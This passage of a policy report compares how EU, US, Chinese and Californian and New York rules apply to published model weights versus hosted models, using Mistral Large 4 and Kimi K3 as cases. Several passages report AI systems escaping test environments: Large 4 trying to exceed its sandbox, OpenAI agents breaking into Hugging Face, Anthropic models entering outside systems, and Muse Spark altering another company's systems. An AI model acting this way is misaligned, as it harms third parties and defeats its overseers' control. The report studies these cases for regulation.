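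Mistral's Large 4 is a recent test of how these rules apply to a staged release. Mistral's changelog lists the model as available in a paid public preview from 6 October 2026, with the weights "coming soon". Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*, which uses the model's nickname, gave 27 October as the public release date. Mistral had promised to publish the weights by the end of the month, and they appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October.

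Mistral used the interval for testing. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* reports that security companies, vetted partners and state institutions worked with the same model with reduced moderation and extended hacking abilities. That version is much closer than the filtered service to what a downloader could obtain. It isn't clear whether any of the testers tried to retrain the model for harmful uses.

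Mistral also claims that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, which it calls the highest rate measured for an open model. The company ran the test itself, and the result applies to the model as shipped. According to news.at, Mistral acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards accordingly. Its vice-president of science, Pierre Stock, told reporters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that the company had prevented it.

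None of this shows whether Large 4 is in the systemic-risk class. News.at found no classification in the company's documents. Mistral's legal site lists the earlier Large 3 simply as a "General Purpose AI Model", but Large 4 is a new model trained from scratch and could be classified differently. It has about a trillion parameters, of which about 52 billion are active, so it would cross the compute threshold after roughly 32 trillion training tokens.

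The hardware gives a second rough estimate. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reports that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and achieves half of that in practice, the whole cluster would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 24 days:

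10²⁵ ÷ (3,800 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 2.1 million seconds

A training run for a model of this size could easily take longer than that, so Large 4 quite plausibly crossed the threshold. Outsiders would need the token count or the length of the run to be sure. The rest of this case assumes that the model is in the class and that Mistral follows the Code, which it signed in July 2025 according to Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*.

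On those assumptions, Mistral had to meet its main duties before 6 October. Selling access to the preview would almost certainly count as placing the model on the market, so Mistral should have finished a full assessment by then, including outside evaluations unless an exception applied. The testing later in October would have missed that deadline, though it would have been in time for the publication of the weights. Mistral may have arranged earlier tests that it didn't announce.

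Measure 7.6 determines whether publishing the weights requires a new assessment. A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the update and a new full assessment before making the change available on the market.

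The better reading is that publishing the weights requires a new assessment if the original assessment relied on controls that only a host has. Mistral could argue that publication doesn't change a model, since the weights are the same numbers on any computer, and the Commission treats the interface version and the download as one model. But the Code's definition allows for versions of a model with different safeguards, and a download without the host's filters fits. The Code also lists release strategies among the sources of systemic risk.

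A developer could avoid the dispute by assessing both releases at the start. Its first report must already list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If those reasons depend on filters, the list should include publishing the weights. If the developer has shown that the model's risk is acceptable even after determined tampering, it has no reason to repeat the assessment just because it publishes the weights later. Mistral announced the open release in advance, so it could have assessed both releases before the preview.

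The model also changed between the preview and publication. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that Mistral was still running reinforcement learning when it launched the preview. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* describes the published version as an upgrade, with better performance after tests by governments and companies. The Code lists further training as an example of a change that can require an update. If the upgrade materially increased the model's dangerous abilities, Mistral needed to complete a new assessment before 29 October, regardless of how the Code treats publication itself. A small improvement within the original safety margin wouldn't have required one.

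Testers may have been short of time. There were 17 business days from the launch of the preview until the day before publication, fewer than the 20 that the Code suggests for most evaluations, and testers could have had the upgraded version for only part of that period. They may have started before the preview, so this doesn't prove that the tests were inadequate. But a three-week staged release leaves little time for outsiders to find a problem and for the developer to fix it.

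Even if a full reassessment isn't necessary, under the Code developers should still run lighter evaluations at suitable points throughout a model's life, and a change in user access is one suggested trigger. The AI Office could remove the uncertainty by stating that developers must always complete a full assessment covering published weights before releasing them, whether they do that assessment at the interface launch or later.

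### How much risk is acceptable?

Largely the same conditions trigger the EU's pre-release duties whether a company publishes a model's weights or serves the model through an interface. The same testing standard also applies to both, though in practice it requires more of publishers. The rules are least clear about how much risk they allow. A signatory, whether host or publisher, may release a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. But each company defines "acceptable" for itself, by setting measurable tiers of capability and explaining which safeguards it needs at each one.

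In the invented example, a 20% limit let the developer host its model but not publish it, because the model could complete 60% of the hazardous tasks without safeguards. Under the Code, another company could set a 70% limit and publish the same model. It would have to justify that limit in its framework, and the AI Office could disagree, but the limit wouldn't breach any number in the Code. Companies can therefore have very different limits, even if each applies the same limit to hosting and publishing.

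The required safety margin reduces this freedom somewhat. It must allow for abilities that the tests missed, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. All three problems are worse for published weights. If a developer can foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable, it must also take measures before it proceeds to keep them acceptable. A host could meet this requirement by planning to tighten its filters later, but a publisher couldn't.

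Companies that apply these rules honestly should therefore set a lower capability limit for published weights, similar to the one in the framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI. The Code doesn't require them to state that limit separately. If it required one limit for hosted models and another for downloads, the AI Office could see, before a particular release is at stake, how far a company lowers its limit to account for losing control of its weights.

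## What can the EU enforce once weights are public?

The AI Office can disagree with a company's risk limit, but at first it could do little in response. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. These powers are most effective when the developer serves the model itself. Once the weights are public, the Commission can still question and fine the developer, but it has very little control over the copies.

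### What each power achieves

The Commission's options range from asking questions to taking a model off the market. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) matches each option to its article in the AI Act.

| Power | Model served through an interface | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Obtains test results and records of use | Obtains test results; the developer has no records of private use |
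| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Requires access from the provider | The AI Office can download the model |
| Order the provider to reduce risks (Article 93) | A fix reaches every user | A fix reaches those who install it |
| Order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | The provider can switch the model off | The provider can stop distributing it; private copies keep working |
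| Fine the provider (Article 101) | Punishes a breach and adds pressure to fix the model | Punishes a breach but retrieves nothing |

Information requests work almost as well against a publisher as against a host. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can demand whatever documents it needs to check compliance, and a provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine. A publisher should have the same risk assessment on file as a host. But a publisher can't report what people do with the model on their own machines, so the Commission has to learn about that from others. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on a model, and another for whistleblowers.

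If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. Only this power works better on published weights, because the Office can retrain them as an attacker would, without asking the developer for access. Staffing may be the bigger constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the evaluation unit just before the powers took effect.

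The weights also don't reveal everything the Office needs to know, such as how many tokens the developer used in training. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), civil-society groups complain that the heaviest duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results.

The two routes differ most in how easily a provider can obey orders. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". A host can obey such an order quickly, much as Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after the US export controls.

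The words "withdraw" and "recall" come from the law on physical products. Withdrawal stops a product from reaching more buyers, while recall gets it back from the people who have it or disables it. Recall works for a toaster because the owner no longer has it after returning it. Someone who returned a file of weights could keep a copy, and the developer has no way to disable that copy. A withdrawal order could still make the developer take down its own download page, which would stop some casual users from getting the weights.

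The Commission's power over commercial hosts is less clear. Article 93 covers providers, and a cloud company that only runs another company's weights normally isn't one. The Commission could order the developer to use any contracts it has with hosts. Authorities could also act against chatbots and other products built on the model, but several bodies share that job. The AI Office supervises products from the model's own developer and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and national authorities supervise most of the rest. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to 高. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the July amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

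Even an order that reached every host would not stop the most determined attackers, who would keep using private copies. It would reduce misuse through hosted services, but hospitals and banks would also stop using the model, which would remove much of the benefit of publishing the weights. The Commission would therefore have good reason to hesitate before issuing such an order.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum is therefore €15 million for a company with turnover below €500 million. A fine requires an intentional or negligent breach, so a publisher that tested thoroughly but still missed a danger may owe nothing.

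A fine for careless testing doesn't retrieve any copies of the weights, so it helps by making developers more careful before they publish. If the model is hosted, a fine can also help after release, because the EU can fine a host that refuses to fix it. A publisher that has taken down its files and posted a corrected version may have nothing left that a fine could make it do.

### Models from before August 2025

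Providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The transition period in Article 111 covers Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose weights will have been public for about three years by the deadline.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission doesn't expect providers to retrain older models or make them unlearn data if that isn't technically or economically feasible, provided they justify this in their documentation. The AI Office may get useful documents in 2027, but an assessment written then can't affect the decision to publish the weights.

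### Developers outside the EU

The Act can apply to developers that have no office in the EU. Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative keeps the technical documentation and deals with the AI Office on the provider's behalf. Open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk.

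The representative gives the AI Office someone in the EU to contact, but has no more control over downloaded copies than the developer does. A fine could also be hard to collect from a foreign company with no assets or customers in the EU, since the company might not pay and the Commission would have little to threaten it with. A foreign host could ignore an order too, though it would usually risk losing paying European customers.

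A model can also reach the EU market inside another company's product. Suppose a developer in Singapore releases a model only outside the EU, and a Spanish firm builds it into a tutoring app for Spanish schools. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the guidelines, this places the model on the EU market, and the Singaporean developer is its provider. But if the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the Spanish firm becomes the provider.

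This rule prevents companies from selling products in the EU that are built on a model nobody is responsible for. But the Spanish firm would have to assess a model it didn't train, probably without the training data or the developer's unpublished tests. If the model carried systemic risk, the firm would also take on the systemic-risk duties. Most firms would sensibly choose a different model.

A developer could avoid the EU's pre-release duties by adding a sentence to its licence that excludes the EU. People in Europe could still download the weights, and people elsewhere could use them against European targets. The exclusion would have to be genuine, and a developer that sold interface access to European customers would struggle to argue that it had stayed out of the market. But for a company that earns little in Europe, excluding the EU may be much cheaper than a worst-case evaluation.

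### Kimi K3

*Kimi's Tightrope* (Webster and Xu) reports that Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, offered its Kimi K3 model only through its own platform from 16 July 2026 until it published the weights on 27 July. By then the EU's duties had applied to new models for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. When its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, the weights had been public for six days.

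K3 probably falls under the presumption of systemic risk. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time. By the Commission's formula, it would cross the compute threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion

The estimate for Llama 3 405B implies that Meta used about that many tokens in 2024, and developers have had little reason to use fewer since. If K3 crossed the threshold, Moonshot should have notified the Commission and completed a risk assessment before opening the interface on 16 July.

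It is unclear from news reports on the launch whether Moonshot notified the Commission, appointed a representative or signed the Code of Practice. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* mentions no licence term excluding the EU, so Moonshot would ordinarily be the provider there. The licence requires businesses that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. As with Mistral Large 4, that condition probably rules out the open-source exemption, so Moonshot would need a representative even if the model posed no systemic risk.

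Those agreements could also make K3 easier to regulate. Webster and Xu argue that the agreements give the US government more ways to restrict the model, because an American host can no longer just download it and start selling access. The same reasoning plausibly applies in the EU. Moonshot should know who its large hosts are, and if its contracts allow, the Commission could order it to stop them from serving European customers.

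K3's size also makes enforcement easier. Its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes and need a server with many graphics chips, so Digital Trends expects cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer it at scale. An order passed on through Moonshot's contracts could therefore stop much of the model's ordinary use in the EU. It would not reach small hosts, companies that run K3 internally or anyone who ignores the licence. The Commission would be much less able to restrict a smaller model with a more permissive licence.

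The Commission would also need a good reason for such an order, because a model can be in the systemic-risk class without being dangerous enough to withdraw. K3 scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that its hacking abilities were far behind theirs in an independent British test.

### Enforcement so far

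The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler says the Office expected companies to have checked whether their models carried systemic risk, appointed a representative where necessary, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The Office asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

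One group of requests, sent to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other, sent to about 20 companies, covered copyright and training data. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, gave these figures, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

At least one request probably went to a company that publishes weights, but the Commission hasn't confirmed this. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission initially named neither the companies nor their countries. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) later quoted Virkkunen as confirming that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received requests. Many leading Chinese developers publish weights, and OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss.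 But nothing the Commission has made public shows that it asked about the special risks of downloadable models.

The most advanced cases involve models whose developers still controlled the weights. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

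In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings, which might be delayed until January 2027. The Commission confirmed only the information requests and had not imposed any penalty.

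These cases could still matter for open weights because they raise the question of whether the Commission can act before a release. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts doubt the Act covers such incidents, since it largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. In a Commission official's view, the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 also requires providers to deal with systemic risks from developing a model, which supports a wider reading. If that reading prevails, the Commission would have a stronger basis for intervening while a developer still holds the only copy of a dangerous model.

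### Acting before publication

The case for checks before release is stronger because the remedies afterward are weak. If a publisher's tests miss a dangerous ability, the Commission can find out what went wrong and still be unable to fix it.

The threat of a fine is probably enough to make a large company with substantial European sales test carefully. It is less likely to work on a foreign developer that could refuse to pay, or on a smaller one, because €15 million is modest next to the cost of training a leading model. Fines also don't help with honest mistakes, which better checks might catch.

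Tests before release can also miss problems, however, and delay keeps the model from everyone who would use it well. If the worst likely outcome is a moderate amount of fraud, taking the model off large platforms and prosecuting the fraudsters may be enough. Checks before publication are most valuable when a single misuse could do severe damage, as with a biological weapon.

Staged release gives the Commission a chance to act before the weights are public. During the interface stage, the developer still holds the weights, so an order to restrict the model should be able to stop their publication. K3's interface stage lasted 11 days, or seven working days counting launch day. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most outside evaluations, so a 36-person unit could hardly have tested the model and reached a decision in seven. If the most capable models had a longer minimum interface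 stage, and the AI Office had the full Model Report from the start, the Commission could realistically order a developer to hold back the weights.

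## How do the United States and other countries treat the two routes?

The EU's testing duties apply whether a developer serves a model or publishes its weights. The US federal government's testing programme is voluntary and reportedly covered only closed models when officials presented it to companies in August 2026. California and New York have laws that treat both routes alike, but these mainly require companies to disclose how they handle risk. China's main duties fall on companies that offer AI services to the public, so a developer that only publishes weights may not have to test the model.

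| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Tests before release | Risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Placing a systemic-risk model on the market, by either route | Evaluation by the developer, including adversarial testing | Each company defines acceptable risk; the AI Office can disagree |
| US federal framework | Closed US models with state-of-the-art capabilities; officials reportedly plan to add powerful open-weight models | Voluntary government review with classified hacking benchmarks | None made public |
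| California | Releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, by either route | The developer's own assessments, which large companies must summarise in public | Each large company sets its own |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same | Much the same |
| China | Offering a generative AI service to the public | Mainly tests of the service's answers | Pass marks for content, not for dangerous capabilities |

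### The 2024 report on open weights

US policy on published weights starts with a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting published weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option of intervening.

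For each risk, officials would choose early-warning indicators, set thresholds for them and list possible responses in advance. Much of the warning would come from closed models, because open-weight models tend to reach the same abilities later, a delay the report calls the "policymaking runway". The report recommends auditing closed models that are more capable than the best open ones, partly to learn what downloadable models will soon be able to do.

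This plan works only if officials have enough time to notice a dangerous ability, judge how serious it is and act before anyone publishes a model that has it. Epoch AI's estimate implies they would have about four months in 2026. NTIA itself warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

The report also recommended that the government decide which models should undergo testing before developers make the weights widely available, and publish the results where possible. It did not set the criteria for choosing those models. It accepted training computation as a first filter but warned that any numerical measure may go out of date. For example, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, although only Llama 2 was large enough to meet the government's definition of a powerful model.

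NTIA reserved restrictions for cases where the added risks of open weights substantially outweigh the added benefits. The government could then limit the public to using a model through a host, or bar download platforms from carrying its weights. This amounts to a stricter limit for published weights than for served models, but NTIA left the level of that limit to be decided later.

### The federal testing framework of 2026

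In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for reviewing powerful new models. Participating companies give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a programme that tests how well advanced American models can hack.

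The White House did not publish the resulting framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a "covered frontier model" as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The sources said it does not clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

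During the review, a company would limit employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. A developer planning to publish its weights could do the same, since the weights stay secret until publication. The exclusion therefore isn't explained by any practical obstacle to reviewing open-weight models before release.

Outsiders can't check the tests either. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the executive order classifies both the hacking benchmarks and the threshold for coverage, which officials share with developers "as appropriate". Hiding the benchmark questions may be justified, since people could train a model to pass them, but a secret threshold is harder to defend because companies need to know in advance whether the review will apply to them.

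Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies most likely to take part in the voluntary review, while Nvidia's open-weight models would be exempt. Industry executives told him that skipping it would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up later. In practice, a few companies that serve their models are under pressure to take part, while a publisher of equally capable weights wouldn't be.

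### Why the framework left out open weights

The White House did not officially explain the exclusion, but The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* quotes relevant remarks by Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. He said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* also suggests the administration may want more American open models after the attention Chinese ones received.

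Cairncross's objection to regulation would apply equally to closed models, which the administration decided to review. His support for open-source AI better explains why open and closed models were treated differently. But a voluntary review of a few highly capable models would place no burden on most open-weight developers, because their models would never reach the threshold.

Another explanation for the exemption is that many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He is probably right that a programme built on voluntary cooperation with Washington won't attract many Chinese companies. But this doesn't explain why the framework exempted American publishers such as Nvidia, which could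 have taken part as easily as OpenAI.

Officials soon seemed to reconsider the exclusion. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that it would last "at least for now". On 5 August, a day after the White House presented the framework to companies, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models. By 13 August, they were preparing to add powerful open-weight models to the testing programme, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

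These reports describe a plan, and no public text shows that the administration carried it out. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished.

An extension would also leave open whether officials should test an open-weight model as shipped or after removing its refusals. For Chinese models that never enter the programme, the government can run such tests only after publication, when the results can help defenders prepare but can't delay the release.

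### The White House accord

Six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, have signed a separate voluntary accord with the administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December 2026 each agreed to set up an internal team and appoint an outside auditor by the end of the month, both to check that its models are safe. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

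The accord is broader than the August framework in one respect, because companies that publish weights have signed it. But one of its main aims is to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. A company can monitor this while it trains a model or runs it on its own servers, but not when someone else runs the model on their own computer. For published weights, the auditor could do the most good by checking the tests before release, but the commitments reported by CNA don't specifically require that.

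### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is binding and makes no exception for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. This definition covers downloadable weights at least as clearly as models served through an interface.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A company that used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the first run and another 2 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning would therefore exceed the threshold. Someone who lightly retrains a downloaded model wouldn't have these duties, because the law covers only developers that have used, or intend to use, that much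 computation themselves.

The high threshold matters more for open weights than the neutral wording does. Llama 3 405B, at an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is well below it. By the formula for sparse models, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens for Kimi K3 to reach it:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion

That is roughly ten times what Meta used for Llama 3 405B, so K3 probably falls outside the California law but inside the EU's systemic-risk class. California has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a capable model below the threshold.

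SB 53 mostly regulates what companies disclose. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also use the report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It must publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

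A company must explain in its framework how it tests for catastrophic risks and how it uses the results when deciding whether to release a model. But the law doesn't prescribe particular tests or cap the risk. Companies must keep the promises they make, so one that promises to retrain its weights, as an attacker would, has to do more than one that promises only to test the model as shipped. This gives companies an incentive to promise little, although researchers and customers can at least see when a framework is weak.

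New York came closer to setting a risk limit. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would probably have been stricter for publishers in practice, since they can't rely on filters to reduce the risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

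### China's rules for services

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, but China's main binding rules on generative AI apply to services. The Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, cover companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without doing so. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

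A developer that uploads weights and runs no public service therefore has a good argument that the measures don't apply to it. If another company builds a public chatbot on those weights, that company takes on the duties. Moonshot and Z.ai both run chatbots, so they can't avoid the process altogether, but it covers the services they run in China, not the weights they publish worldwide.

China's tests also suit services better than weights. In February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee set out technical requirements for generative AI services. A service should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and at most 5% of those it ought to answer. Many of the forbidden topics concern politics, discrimination and other unlawful content. A model can score well and still have dangerous hacking ability, and anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away.

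The same document told companies that build on someone else's foundation model to use one that the authorities have registered. Publishers that want Chinese businesses to use their models therefore have a commercial reason to have them checked. A voluntary national framework, revised in September 2025, also warns that flaws in an open-source model can spread to products built on it. None of this clearly requires publishers to run a worst-case evaluation before releasing weights. The closest thing in China to such a requirement is the framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI and adopted voluntarily.

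### Export controls

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to extend these controls to model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models.

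The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It excluded open-weight models, and also closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones. The second exclusion resembles the security exemption in the EU's Code of Practice.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the rule controlled a narrow class of models and left out most open-source AI development. That is fair, but a licence requirement would have done nothing about copies already in circulation. The more important question is whether the government could use export law to stop the first publication. NTIA had suggested that existing export law or a new act of Congress might allow this, but did not examine the legal authority in detail. Stopping publication also raises constitutional doubts. An essay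 on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that US export rules exempt widely disseminated software, which broadly reflects the First Amendment's protection of access to information.

The special control on weights no longer exists. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed the entry for model weights in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

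The government has nevertheless used export controls against served models. In June 2026 it issued an order to Anthropic covering both Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, even one living in the United States, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The legal basis was doubtful because the model stays on the company's servers when a customer abroad sends it a question. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that such access is an export.

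Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out the irony that open weights had escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are published. The US government thus acted most forcefully against the kind of model that developers could already monitor and correct.

### Controlling chips and hosts

Export controls can still affect open-weight models before they exist by making it harder to get the computing power to train them. The November 2026 rule focuses on this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule should stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by using data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them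 to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip capacity. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so a Chinese company could rent roughly 760 of them from one data centre without triggering the rule. At 50% utilisation, those chips would take about ten months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The rule would therefore slow the training of large models but not prevent it, and an efficient developer could build a capable model sooner, using less compute than that threshold.

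It is also open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. A bill to give the bureau clearer authority has not become law.

Chip controls may put more pressure on a Chinese developer that serves its model than on one that publishes the weights. A developer that serves its model needs enough chips to handle all its customers' requests, while one that publishes can let American or European cloud companies run the model on their own hardware for their own customers, which the controls aren't meant to prevent. If chips become scarcer in China, publishing weights could become the easier way to reach foreign users.

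Some US officials have considered acting against those hosts. Lawfare describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Hosting liability could reduce ordinary commercial use quickly, because large cloud companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose. But it would penalise models for being Chinese, whether or not anyone had shown them to be dangerous, while American open-weight models with the same abilities would remain available.

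## Should the duties be equal, stricter or lighter for published weights?

The EU applies the same duties to published weights and to models served through an interface, while Washington's testing programme left out open weights. Researchers and commentators are similarly divided, although most want somebody to test a highly capable model before its developer publishes it. They disagree mainly about how much danger is acceptable and how much proof a government should need before it stops a release.

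### Equal duties

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that ordinary use of both open-weight models and models served through an interface carries serious and foreseeable risks. On this view, a developer should have to reduce those risks to an acceptable level whether or not it makes the "separate business decision" to publish the weights.

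He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta offers only as a service. During a security test, the model reached the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured the set-up, and it then altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be strange to require careful tests of version 1.1 and none of version 1.2, which Meta can't correct once people have downloaded it.

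This is a good argument against exempting open weights, but it doesn't settle what the equal duty should contain. Testing both kinds of model only as shipped would miss what a downloader can do. The same rule can also be impossible for developers who publish weights to meet. A law that required every developer to suspend abusive users, or to correct a dangerous flaw for everyone within a week, would in effect ban publishing weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes such a ban and expects open-weight models to need a different set of safety rules.

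MacCarthy answers two other objections. One is that safety controls on open models are pointless because anyone can remove them. He replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, since a host can inspect fine-tuning data or shut the service off, and distillation produces a separate model and leaves the original's safeguards in place. But the objection still fails, because even if every safeguard on a published model were useless, the developer could test the model without them to decide whether to publish it.

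The other objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on a model that fails its tests. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. He compares the ban with laws against guns and child sexual abuse material. The comparison with abuse material is closer, because those files are also easy to copy, and governments still think it worthwhile to make them harder to get. He accepts that companies and servers outside US jurisdiction are the real difficulty. He proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical risks and letting foreign models into the US market only if they follow the same safety rules.

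### A stricter limit

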